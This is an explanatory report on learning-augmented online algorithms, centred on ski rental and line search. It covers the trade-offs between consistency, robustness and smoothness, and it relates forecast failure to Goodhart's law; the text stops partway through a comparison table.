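# How far to trust a forecast: using a predictor while hedging against its failure

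## What it means to trust a forecast

An algorithm with predictions (or learning-augmented algorithm) is a decision procedure that uses a forecast but still has a guarantee that applies when the forecast is wrong. Computer scientists have built a theory of such algorithms since about 2018. Economists faced a related problem in the 1970s, when central banks began to guide policy by statistics that had tracked inflation well, and the relationship broke down. That observation became Goodhart's law. In both settings, somebody has a good but fallible predictor and must decide how much to rely on it.

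### The ski-rental question

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for a one-time price $B$. A skier who knew how long the season would last would buy at once if it ran to $B$ days or more, and otherwise rent. But the skier has to choose each morning without knowing whether the season will continue, and a purchase is final. Problems that require decisions before the relevant facts are known are called *online* decision problems. Ski rental is the textbook case because many real choices have the same structure, such as whether to keep renting cloud servers or buy servers, and whether to pay for parking by the day or buy a permit.

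Let $x$ be the true number of days. The *hindsight optimum* is the cost of the best plan open to someone who knew $x$ from the start, here $\mathrm{OPT}(x)=\min\{x,B\}$. The *competitive ratio* of an algorithm is its cost divided by the hindsight optimum, for whichever season makes that quotient largest:

$$\sup_x \frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}.$$

Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for $B-1$ days and buy on day $B$. If the skis cost 100, the worst case is a season of 100 days or more. The skier then pays 99 in rent and 100 for the skis, which is 1.99 times the hindsight optimum of 100. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) gives the general limit on this ratio as $1+(B-1)/B$, and most authors round it to 2. A skier who draws the purchase day at random from a suitable distribution can reduce the expected ratio to $e/(e-1)\approx 1.58$, because the length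 of a season fixed beforehand cannot depend on the day drawn. Both rules are *baseline algorithms*, meaning that they ignore forecasts and have a known worst-case guarantee.

Suppose the skier also has a forecast, with no guarantee of accuracy, that the season will last $y$ days, perhaps from a model of the weather and of what other skiers have done. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) begins with a skier who trusts the forecast completely, buying on the first morning if $y\ge B$ and otherwise renting to the end. If the forecast is exact, this skier pays the hindsight optimum. But if the forecast is 50 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 in rent when buying would have cost 100, and the ratio grows without limit as the season lengthens. Forecasting too long a season does less damage. If the snow melts after a day, the skier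 has spent 100 instead of 1, but the skier never spends more than the price of the skis.

### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Once there is a forecast, an algorithm's cost depends on two things, the truth and the forecast, so write it $\mathrm{ALG}(x,y)$. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define the two central quantities as follows. *Consistency* is the worst competitive ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and *robustness* is the worst over every possible forecast, however wrong:

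$$c=\sup_{x}\frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x,x)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)},\qquad r=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x,y)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}.$$

Smaller is better for both measures, and 1 is perfect, so a large robustness figure means the algorithm is fragile. The fixed baseline rule scores 1.99 on both when skis cost 100. The face-value rule has $c=1$ and an infinite $r$.

A *hedge* is any rule that gives up some of the gain under a good forecast to limit the loss under a bad one. It accepts a $c$ above 1 to make $r$ finite, but it usually cannot lower $r$ to the baseline's ratio without giving up the forecast's benefit. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, that an algorithm that is robust in this sense may still have a worse worst case than one that ignores the forecast. A pair $(c, r)$ is *Pareto-optimal* when no algorithm can improve one of the two numbers without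 worsening the other.

Neither number covers the ordinary case, a forecast that is somewhat off. That is the business of *smoothness*, which describes how gradually the guarantee worsens as the error $\eta=|x-y|$ grows. In symbols it is a non-decreasing function $f$ with

$$\frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x,y)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}\le f\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}\right)\quad\text{for all } x,y.$$

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, point out that if the same sequence of events happens twice, the total error doubles although the predictor has become no worse. Dividing the error by the optimum cancels out this doubling. Other authors measure error in other ways, so two smoothness curves are comparable only if they use the same measure.

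It is easy to assume that a smooth algorithm must be robust. The face-value rule is a counterexample. Kumar and colleagues prove that its cost never exceeds $\mathrm{OPT}+\eta$, so its ratio is at most $1+\eta/\mathrm{OPT}$, which is as gentle a slope as anyone could ask for. It just never levels off. The reverse combination exists too. An algorithm is *brittle* if its guarantee falls to the robustness bound at an arbitrarily small error, that is, if for every $\varepsilon>0$

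$$\sup_{x,y:\,|x-y|\le\varepsilon x}\frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x,y)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}=r.$$

Real forecasts are rarely exact, so anyone who runs a brittle algorithm can count only on $r$, and a good $c$ helps very little.

Many algorithms have a *trust parameter* $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets before the outcome is known. Consistency and robustness are then functions of it, $c(\lambda)$ and $r(\lambda)$. In this report, a smaller $\lambda$ means more trust. For ski rental, Kumar and colleagues use $\lambda$ to move the purchase day. In their scheduling algorithm, from the same paper, a larger $\lambda$ means more trust, so the convention is worth checking in the original papers. The choice of $\lambda$ cannot depend on the forecast's error, because the skier learns the error only when the season ends.

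None of these definitions includes the probability that the forecast is right. The same algorithm gives a skier the same $c$ and $r$ whether the forecaster is excellent or flips a coin. This is a strength because the guarantees hold without any knowledge of the predictor, but $c$ and $r$ alone are not enough to choose $\lambda$. The usual definitions also leave out the price of obtaining the forecast, as Zhao and colleagues note.

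### Where the framework came from

Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan pioneered competitive analysis in 1985, according to the introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* (2020). Competitive analysis is appealing because it assumes nothing about the future, but this also makes it too cautious. Researchers tried to make it less cautious by assuming, for example, that the input comes from a fixed distribution or arrives in random order, but such assumptions are often hard to check.

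Another line of work, on online algorithms with advice, studied how many bits an algorithm needs from an infallible helper who knows the future. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) traces the move from this setting to "untrusted" advice, which may be false.

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii approached the problem from machine learning. They treated the predictor as a black box, made no assumption about how its errors are distributed, and asked for an algorithm that improves as the forecast does but never does much worse than the best method that uses no forecast. Their test case was caching. A cache is a small, fast memory that, when full, must drop an item to make room for a new one. In hindsight, the best item to drop is the one whose next request is furthest in the future. The obvious way to use a predictor is therefore to forecast when each item will next be requested and drop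 the one with the latest predicted request.

They constructed a request sequence on which this performs badly. The cache has room for two items. Item *a* is requested once, then *b* and *c* alternate for a long stretch, and the cycle repeats. The predictor makes two mistakes per cycle, and the serious one is forecasting that *a* will return almost immediately. So *a* stays in the cache, and every request for *b* or *c* misses. A cycle of 101 requests therefore has 100 misses, compared with 2 for the best choices in hindsight. Yet the forecasts are off by only one position on average over the cycle, so a low average error, the usual goal in machine learning, did not prevent the misses. Their own algorithm incorporates the forecasts into an older randomised method that limits the harm from bad forecasts.

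Kumar and colleagues presented their results on ski rental and job scheduling at a conference the same year, and current usage of "robustness" follows theirs. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii used "robust" for what is now called smoothness and "competitive" for what is now called robustness. In a later survey, *Algorithms with Predictions*, Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) describe the shared aim as near-optimal performance when forecasts are good and the old worst-case behaviour when they are badly wrong.

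### Goodhart's law

A skier has one forecast and two options. In many other decisions, a predictor scores thousands of options and the decision-maker takes the one with the highest score. The score is then a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the *true objective*, which is what the decision-maker actually wants.

In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart described what can go wrong. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists the paper as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law". Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so each targeted the measure of the money supply that had until then had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would explain some of that, but Goodhart recalls in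 the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he was struck by how the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. His law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper theory behind it. Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is now more familiar.

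Goodhart's law had little evidence behind it at first, and it covers several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2018), gives basketball examples of three of them. For example, a scout might pick players by height.

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing a high proxy also means choosing high noise. Height does help in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably be a worse player than the best professional, who at the time stood 6 feet 3.
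- *Extremal*: at extreme values of the proxy, the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 and needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: proxy and goal go together, but the proxy does not bring the goal about, so forcing it up achieves nothing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.
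- *Adversarial*: other people learn what the proxy is and work on it for their own ends. Hopeful players lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable wherever the measure is inexact. The other effects depend on circumstances and on how hard someone optimises. In Demski and Garrabrant's rough ordering, regressional problems appear first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial ones. The ordering is an informal judgement, but it implies that a proxy that held up under light optimisation may still fail under heavy optimisation.

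### Three ways a trusted forecast fails

The two literatures have different pictures of where error comes from. Put together, they suggest three cases.

The forecast may have been *wrong already*, as the forecast of 50 days was, whatever the skier did with it. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii list ordinary reasons for this. Engineers train most predictors to do well on average, which can mean large errors on a few unusual inputs, and the guarantees of learning theory no longer hold when conditions differ from those in the training data. Zhao and colleagues imagine a program that adds and removes servers according to predicted demand, but was trained on traffic that no longer looks the same. A deeper problem is the *misspecified model*, which cannot match the real process under any setting of its parameters, so more data will not fix it. Consistency and robustness apply most naturally when the forecast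 was already wrong, since the error is a fact about the world and the open question is how much loss to risk on it.

A forecast can also be wrong because someone deliberately made it wrong. Zhao and colleagues observe that a person who understands a predictor may manipulate its inputs, and that the error is then no longer fixed but depends on what everybody stands to gain. The robustness bound still holds, because it covers every forecast, including a malicious one, but there is less reason to trust the forecast. If somebody profits whenever a bad forecast is believed, exact forecasts may become rare, and the consistency figure, which assumes an exact forecast, may hardly ever apply. Past accuracy is also weak evidence, since a manipulator can wait until the stakes are high enough.

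A forecast can also fail because *the decision-maker's own search picked out the predictor's errors*. This can happen without any tampering, even if the predictor is accurate on average. Suppose a firm scores a thousand designs and builds the one with the top score. Designs that the predictor overrates crowd towards the top of the list, and the harder the firm searches, the more of them it finds. A good record on typical designs is therefore weak evidence that the predictor is right about the winner, which was chosen for its extreme score. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are both failures of this kind. The skier doesn't face this problem, because there is only one season to forecast and no list to pick from.

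One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would remove the error. If the decision-maker stopped using the forecast, an error that was already there would remain, but nobody would have a reason to plant one. If the firm built a randomly chosen design instead of the top scorer, the predictor's error on that design would be its usual size.

Some real cases don't fit neatly into one category. In Goodhart's own case, banks and borrowers could adjust their behaviour to the target, but each central bank had also picked the measure with the best past record, and some of that record may have been luck. Causal Goodhart is also hard to classify. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses an accurate model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Nobody cheated, but the planner's own action broke the relationship. This is closest to the errors of search,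 although the failure came from building the windmills rather than from choosing where to put them. A search can also produce its own adversaries. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that work as adversarial strategies, for instance when the options are computer programs and one of them is itself built to find ways of scoring well.

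## Choosing how much to trust: renting or buying skis

Kumar and colleagues limit the losses of the face-value rule by using the trust parameter $\lambda$ to set the purchase day. If the forecast is for $B$ days or more, the skier buys on the morning of day $\lambda B$. If it is for fewer than $B$ days, the skier rents at first and buys only if the season reaches day $B/\lambda$. (Both days round up to a whole number.) A skier who expects a long season therefore waits a little in case it turns out short, and one who expects a short season stops relying on the forecast if the season lasts long enough.

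### Two guarantees, case by case

Take a long forecast first, $y\ge B$. If the season ends before day $\lambda B$, the skier has only rented and has paid exactly the hindsight optimum. If it lasts until then or longer, the skier pays at most $\lambda B$ in rent and $B$ for the skis, and nothing after that. The total is at most $(1+\lambda)B$ however long the season runs, so the ratio depends only on the optimum. When the forecast is exact, the season lasts at least $B$ days, the optimum is $B$, and the ratio is at most

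$$\frac{(1+\lambda)B}{B}=1+\lambda.$$

The worst season for this skier ends on the very day of the purchase. In hindsight it would have been best to rent for those $\lambda B$ days, so the ratio can be as high as

$$\frac{(1+\lambda)B}{\lambda B}=1+\frac1\lambda.$$

If a short forecast, $y<B$, is exact, the season ends before day $B$, the skier rents throughout, and the ratio is 1. If the season instead reaches day $B/\lambda$, the skier has paid almost $B/\lambda$ in rent and now pays $B$ for skis that would have cost $B$ on the first morning. The ratio is again $1+1/\lambda$. Consistency is the larger ratio of the two exact cases, so the rule has $c=1+\lambda$ and $r=1+1/\lambda$.

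With skis priced at 100 and $\lambda=1/2$, the skier buys on day 50 after a long forecast and on day 200 after a short one. After a long forecast, the skier pays 49 in rent and 100 for the skis, which is 1.49 times the optimum if the forecast was right and 2.98 times if the season lasts only 50 days. After a short forecast and a season of 200 days or more, the skier pays 299, or 2.99 times the optimum. The general guarantees of 1.5 and 3 are slightly higher because they include rent for the day of purchase, which the skier avoids by buying in the morning.

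| $\lambda$ | Purchase day after a long forecast | Purchase day after a short forecast | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 34 | 300 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 101 |

At $\lambda=1$ both purchase days are day 100, so the forecast has no influence and the skier follows the baseline algorithm. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the skier follows the face-value rule, buying on the first morning or practically never, and robustness grows without limit. In between, consistency $c$ and robustness $r$ satisfy $(c-1)(r-1)=1$, so cutting the overpayment under a correct forecast from 50% to 10% raises the worst overpayment from 200% to 1,000%.

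### Why no deterministic rule escapes the curve

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, show that no deterministic rule, meaning one that always responds to the same forecast with the same purchase day, can choose a better day. They note that two earlier papers contain the same bound.

Suppose renting skis costs 1 per day, buying them costs 100, and the forecast is for a 1,000-day season. The skier insists on paying at most 1.5 times the optimum if the forecast is right, which means at most 150. Never buying would cost 1,000, so the skier must buy on some day $t$, for a total cost of $t-1+100$. This is at most 150 only if $t\le 51$. But the season might end on day $t$ despite the forecast. A deterministic skier would still buy that day, because the two seasons look the same until then. The skier would pay $t+99$ when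 renting throughout would have cost $t$. Since $t\le 51$, that is at least $150/51\approx 2.94$ times the optimum.

For a general price the same steps give $t\le\lambda B+1$, and hence

$$r\;\ge\;\frac{t+B-1}{t}\;\ge\;1+\frac{B-1}{\lambda B+1},$$

which approaches $1+1/\lambda$ as the skis get more expensive. Apart from rounding, then, the pair $(1+\lambda,\,1+1/\lambda)$ is Pareto-optimal. More computing power would not help, because the skier lacks information about the future and has no way to calculate it.

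The argument applies only to forecasts longer than $(1+\lambda)B$ days, and the rule can be improved for other forecasts. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, assess the rule separately for each forecast and find two places where it wastes money. One is the long wait after a short forecast. If the forecast is exact, the season ends before day $B$, so planning to buy on day $B$ works just as well as planning to wait until day $B/\lambda$. The earlier date also lowers the worst ratio to the baseline's $2-1/B$, which is 1.99 instead of 2.99 in the running example. The later date can help when a forecast is slightly too low. If the forecast is 95 days and the season lasts 105, renting to the end costs 105, but buying on day 100 costs 199.

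The original rule also wastes money when the forecast is just above $B$. With a forecast of 120 days, the skier can rent for all 120 days and buy on day 121 only if there is still snow. This costs 1.2 times the optimum if the forecast is exact and 2.2 times at worst, compared with 1.49 and 2.98 for buying on day 50. Li and colleagues simulated 10,000 seasons of between 1 and 1,000 days, with skis priced at 100 and $\lambda=1/2$. Their revised rule consistently had a lower average ratio than both the original rule and the baseline.

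### Drawing the purchase day at random

The worst season in the lower bound ends on the purchase day, so drawing that day at random helps here just as it does without a forecast. Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule draws the day from the first $\lambda B$ days after a long forecast and from the first $B/\lambda$ days after a short one, with later days somewhat more likely. When the skis are expensive, the guarantees on expected cost are close to

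$$c=\frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda}},\qquad r=\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

For cheaper skis the robustness figure is a little worse, and the conference version of the paper stated it slightly too low. At $\lambda=1$, consistency and robustness are both the familiar 1.58.

Choosing the buying day at random, rather than fixing it, lets a skier who accepts a robustness of 3 have a consistency of about 1.22 instead of 1.5. A skier who wants a consistency of 1.1 has a worst expected ratio of about 5.7 instead of 11.

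Randomised rules have a frontier of their own. Wei and Zhang prove that any rule with robustness $r$ must have

$$c\;\ge\; r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{r-1}\right),$$

and Kumar and colleagues' rule attains this in the limit of expensive skis. The proof starts from the fact that a randomised rule is just a list of probabilities, one for each possible purchase day. The expected cost of any given season is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Asking for a certain $c$ and $r$ therefore produces a system of linear inequalities, and Wei and Zhang work out when the system has a solution.

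Researchers have worked out the randomised frontier for only a few problems. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues, 2026) lists ski rental among them and almost fully determines the frontier for online bidding, where a player submits rising bids until one reaches a hidden threshold and pays the sum of those bids. Without a forecast, the best deterministic bidder can guarantee to pay at most 4 times the threshold. A randomised bidder with a forecast can keep its average payment within that limit however wrong the forecast is, and by the paper's formula pay only about 1.2 times the threshold when the forecast is exact.

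The words "on average" matter to somebody who will ski for one season. Dinitz, Im and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental*, find that the classical randomised rule, which uses no forecast, has more than a 37% chance of a ratio above 2. If skis cost 100 and the season lasts 50 days, the skier has about a 38% chance of having bought by the end, and so of having paid at least 100 for 50 days of skiing. The deterministic baseline's ratio never exceeds 1.99. When Dinitz and colleagues cap the probability of a bad ratio, the best distribution of purchase days changes shape completely, with jumps and with stretches where a later purchase becomes less likely.

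Even with a randomised rule, hedging still does worse than blind trust when the forecast is good. Li and colleagues tested randomised rules on records of a smartphone's idle periods, where staying awake corresponds to renting and going to sleep to buying. Their own rule did best except when the forecasts were very accurate, in which case blind trust did better.

### An exact one-for-one exchange

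The trade-off is especially simple in another stopping problem. A house seller receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller knows the probability distribution of each offer, but not the amount. A classical theorem called the prophet inequality guarantees that the seller can average at least half as much as a prophet who sees all the offers in advance.

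The owner now receives a forecast of the actual amounts. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi, 2026) uses $C$ for the share of the prophet's average that the owner secures when the forecast is exact, and $R$ for the share under the worst forecast. Larger values are better here, unlike with the cost ratios above, because these are shares of a reward. If the forecast can err in any direction, then $C+R\le 1$.

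Two offers are enough for the proof. The first is always worth 1. The second is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, so the prophet averages 1.99, as does an owner who follows an exact forecast. If the forecasts are exactly reversed, the same owner waits for the second offer whenever it is worthless and takes the first whenever the second is worth 100, for an average of 0.01. Now suppose the owner takes the first offer with probability $p$ after a forecast of nothing, and waits with probability $q$ after a forecast of 100. The average is close to $p+q$ under exact forecasts and $2-(p+q)$ under reversed ones. The two averages sum to 2, and the prophet's average approaches 2 as the prize becomes rarer and larger, so the owner's two shares of the prophet's average sum to 1 in the limit.

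A biased coin is enough to reach any point on this line. An owner who follows the forecast half the time, and otherwise uses the classical rule, secures three quarters of the prophet's average when the forecast is exact and a quarter when it is useless. Deterministic ski rental turns out to obey the same equation. If each ratio is turned upside down, so that it gives the optimum as a share of what the skier paid, then

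$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}+\frac{1}{1+1/\lambda}=1.$$

This may be only a coincidence, since the proofs have little in common and a randomised skier can beat the line.

The trade-off is much milder if the owner knows which way the forecast errs. Brüstle and colleagues' main result covers forecasts that never exceed the best offer. The owner can then safely refuse anything below the forecast, because at least one offer will reach it. Combined with a suitable minimum price, this rule keeps the guarantee of one half when the forecast is uninformative and gives three quarters when it is exact. No rule that keeps the guarantee of one half can do better than three quarters with an exact forecast. In some other problems, the trade-off nearly disappears.

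### Putting a probability on the forecast

The frontier tells a skier which pairs are available, but to choose among them the skier needs some idea of how often the forecast is right. Here is an illustration. Suppose the forecast is for a long season and is right with probability $q$. When it is wrong, suppose the season ends on the worst possible day, the day of the purchase. The average ratio is then

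$$q(1+\lambda)+(1-q)\left(1+\frac1\lambda\right)=1+q\lambda+\frac{1-q}{\lambda}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ costs more when the forecast is right and saves more when it is wrong. The two effects balance where the derivative $q-(1-q)/\lambda^2$ is zero, which gives

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad\text{with an average ratio of } 1+2\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

For $q=0.9$ this means $\lambda=1/3$, a purchase on day 34 and an average of 1.6. Ignoring the forecast would give 2. Buying on the first morning would give $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 100=10.9$, so under these assumptions even a forecast that is right nine times in ten does not justify complete trust. At $q=0.99$ the best $\lambda$ is about 0.1 and the average is 1.2. At $q=1/2$ the formula gives $\lambda=1$, and for any lower $q$ the skier does best to ignore the forecast. Solving the formula for $q$ gives $q=1/(1+\lambda^2)$, so a skier who sets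 $\lambda=1/2$ is behaving as if the forecast were right four times in five.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, derive the same formula as a guarantee. They assume only that the forecast is right with at least a stated probability, then look for the lowest expected ratio that holds whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. On that reading, the worst-day assumption is a precaution rather than a claim about the weather.

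This assumption is very pessimistic as a description of real seasons, though, and the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose instead that after a wrong forecast the season is equally likely to end on any of the first 99 days. With $q=0.9$ and skis at 100, the best purchase day moves from day 34 to day 9, and the average ratio falls to 1.25. A skier who still bought on day 34 would average 1.38. The skier also has to know $q$ beforehand, but in practice it comes from a track record. And $q$ has to stay the same whichever $\lambda$ the skier picks, which might not hold if somebody profits from the skier's mistakes.

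The illustration averages ratios, not amounts of money, and this affects when to buy. Overpaying by 99 multiplies the cost of a one-day season by 100 but only about doubles the cost of a long one. In money, a season that ends on the purchase day always wastes 99, whichever of the first 100 days that is. Waiting then only adds rent when the forecast is right, so a skier who measures overpayment in money should buy on the first morning, for any $q$ above zero. Sun and colleagues prefer the average of ratios, partly because it is the more common measure for ski rental and partly because it combines consistency and robustness neatly.

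The advice to ignore a forecast with $q\le 1/2$ also applies only to longer forecasts. Sun and colleagues design a deterministic rule, optimal for their criterion, that benefits even from weak forecasts of fewer than about $1.62B$ days. After such a forecast it buys on day $B$, the same improvement that Li and colleagues found by a different method, and its expected ratio is at most $2-q$. A short forecast that is right only 40% of the time therefore lowers the guarantee from 2 to 1.6. For longer forecasts, the square-root formula still applies.

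### Average or worst case?

Judging a strategy by its average result makes the most sense when somebody makes the same kind of decision many times, no single loss is serious, and the future resembles the past. For example, a company that decides every week whether to rent or buy servers cares about its total bill. If it protects each decision against the worst case, it pays for that protection even in the many weeks when nothing goes wrong.

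Judging plans by their average cost also lets the decision-maker use more of the predictor's information. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) gives an example with skis that cost 3 and a season that lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days with probability 0.2. Buying at once costs 3, and renting throughout costs 1.8 on average. The best plan is to rent for one day and buy on day 2, which costs 1.6 on average, because a season that lasts past the first day is certain to last five. With only the mean forecast of 1.8 days, the decision-maker would have rented throughout.

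Even a perfect probability forecast leaves some unavoidable loss. Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, describe a season that is equally likely to last $B/2$ or $2B$ days. The lowest average cost a skier who knows these odds can achieve is $B$, while the hindsight optimum averages $\tfrac34 B$. They therefore compare the skier with the best plan available to someone who knows the true odds, which isolates the loss caused by a bad forecast. Consistency and robustness still conflict under this comparison. One version of their algorithm has a trust parameter $\lambda$, and its average cost is again bounded in two ways. It is at most $1+\lambda$ times the best plan's average cost plus a loss that depends on the forecast's error, and it never exceeds $1+1/\lambda$ times the best plan's average cost.

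Worst-case guarantees make more sense when a decision comes only once, when a large loss would be ruinous, or when nobody can defend a probability. Electricity prices are an example of the last case. In *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026) study a buyer who must acquire a fixed amount of energy by a deadline and pays an extra charge on the largest single purchase. They argue that worst-case guarantees are useful here because prices are hard to predict and their pattern shifts over time, but that planning purely for the worst is often too conservative. They also prove that a buyer who wants near-optimal costs when the forecast is exact must accept a weaker worst-case guarantee. With day-ahead prices as forecasts, their algorithms came within about 20% of the hindsight optimum on average in four US grid regions. Those price records were fairly predictable,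 so the result is better evidence of how the algorithms perform with good forecasts than with bad ones.

A skier who cares only about the worst-case ratio $r$ will always choose $\lambda=1$ and ignore the forecast. It is more sensible to choose the largest tolerable ratio $r_{\max}$ and then trust the forecast as much as that limit allows, by setting $\lambda=1/(r_{\max}-1)$. For example, a skier who can bear to pay at most four times the optimum sets $\lambda=1/3$. The skier who averages with $q=0.9$ makes the same choice, but setting a limit doesn't require naming a probability.

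Other criteria fall between the average and the worst case. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) uses conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over the worst X% of outcomes, where X is chosen in advance. At 100% this is the ordinary average, and as X shrinks it approaches the worst case. A randomising skier who dislikes the 37% chance of a bad ratio could choose X to reflect how much they dislike it.

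Kim and Fan combine the two criteria more directly. Their skier computes the purchase day with the lowest average cost under the forecast distribution, then moves it, if necessary, into the range from $\lambda B$ to $B/\lambda$. These limits cap the ratio at about $1+1/\lambda$, however wrong the distribution is. If skis cost 90, $\lambda=1/3$, and the season is equally likely to last 40 or 180 days, the best purchase day is day 41, with an average cost of 85. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, the skier would buy either on day 30, at a cost of 119 in both seasons, or on day 270, at an average cost of 110. The cap adds no cost in this example because day 41 is already inside the permitted range of 30 to 270. If the forecast had made an immediate purchase look best, the skier would have had to pay 29 days' rent first to keep the cap.

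## What happens when the forecast is slightly wrong

An algorithm with a Pareto-optimal pair of guarantees can still lose everything it gained from the forecast when the forecast is off by 1%. The clearest example is a search along a line.

### Searching a line

A searcher stands on an endless straight road. A target lies somewhere on it, at least 1 unit away, but the searcher doesn't know how far or in which direction. Someone who knew would walk straight there, so the hindsight optimum is the distance to the target. The searcher has to alternate between the two directions, going further each time. Without a forecast, the best deterministic plan is to make each trip twice as long as the last, which keeps the total walk to at most 9 times the distance to the target.

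Now suppose the searcher has a forecast $y$ of the target's position $x$. In the plan that Benomar and Perchet analyse, each trip is $b$ times as long as the one before, and the searcher scales the trips so that one of them ends exactly at the forecast position. The number $b$, which is at least 2, sets the amount of trust, and here a larger value means more trust. The guarantees are

$$c=\frac{b+1}{b-1},\qquad r=1+\frac{2b^2}{b-1}.$$

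With $b=2$, the two numbers are 3 when the forecast is good and 9 in the worst case, so the searcher gains from a good forecast and keeps the baseline's worst case. With $b=3$, they are 2 and 10. No deterministic plan can improve one number without worsening the other.

With $b=3$ and a forecast of 81 units to the right, the searcher walks 1 unit right, 3 left, 9 right, 27 left and 81 right, returning to the start between trips. If the target is at 81, the first four round trips cover $2(1+3+9+27)=80$ units and the last leg adds 81. The total of 161 is just under twice the optimum.

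If the target is at 82, the searcher turns round one unit short of it, walks back to the start, goes 243 units to the left, comes back, and only then reaches the target. The total is

$$2(1+3+9+27+81+243)+82=810,$$

or 9.9 times the optimum. A smaller error doesn't help. With the target at 81.1 the ratio is 9.98. Any underestimate, however small, adds the same two trips, one of length $y$ and one of length $by$. The ratio for a distant target is then about $1+\frac{2b^2}{b-1}\cdot\frac{y}{x}$, which approaches the robustness bound as the forecast gets closer to the truth from below. The plan is therefore brittle.

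Overestimates are much less harmful. With $b=3$, a forecast that is 10% too far raises the ratio from 2 to 2.1. Large underestimates can also do less harm than small ones. If the forecast is one ninth of the true distance, the target lies exactly at the end of a later trip and the ratio is again 2.

The searcher can allow for a slight underestimate by walking a little past 81 before turning, but lengthening only that trip increases the worst-case ratio on the left. A target just beyond 27 on the left already requires walking $2(1+3+9+27+81)+27=269$, or 9.96 times the optimum, and lengthening the trip to the right by more than half a unit would push this above 10. Lengthening every trip by 2% avoids the problem and raises consistency only to 2.02. Underestimates of up to almost 2% are then harmless, but one of 3% still makes the searcher walk nearly 10 times the optimum, so a fixed margin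 raises the error at which the distance jumps but does not remove the jump.

A searcher who knows the largest possible error can avoid the sudden drop in performance, but this requires an assumption about the forecast that robustness guarantees don't need. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) also warns that algorithms designed around an assumed error limit can do worse for a large range of errors, notably when the forecast is very accurate. In line search, though, allowing a small margin for error adds very little to the distance searched.

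### Inflating the forecast at random

Benomar and Perchet's repair is to draw the margin at random. The searcher replaces $y$ with

$$\tilde y=(1+s\,\xi)\,y,\qquad \Pr(\xi\ge t)=\frac{1}{(1+t)^2},$$

and then follows the same plan. The random number $\xi$ is never negative and averages 1, so $s$ is the average inflation. With $s=0.5$ the searcher inflates the forecast by 50% on average, though half the time by less than 21%. For $s$ up to 1 and an error $\eta=|x-y|$, the expected ratio is at most

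$$\frac{b+1+2s}{b-1}+\begin{cases}\dfrac{2(1+s)}{b-1}\cdot\dfrac{\eta}{x} & \text{if the forecast is too high,}\\[2ex]\dfrac{4(b+1)}{s}\cdot\dfrac{\eta}{x} & \text{if it is too low.}\end{cases}$$

With $b=3$ and $s=0.5$, the guarantee for an exact forecast rises from 2 to 2.5. For a forecast 1% too low, the bound is $2.5+32\times 0.01=2.82$, compared with almost 10 without the inflation. The inflated forecast still falls short about 4% of the time, in which case the searcher makes the two extra trips. Robustness remains 10 for every draw because the original plan has that guarantee for any forecast, including an inflated one.

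The table compares the options for $b=3$ and a distant target. The figures for random inflation are upper bounds on the expected ratio.

| Inflation of the forecast | Exact forecast | 1% too low | 5% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
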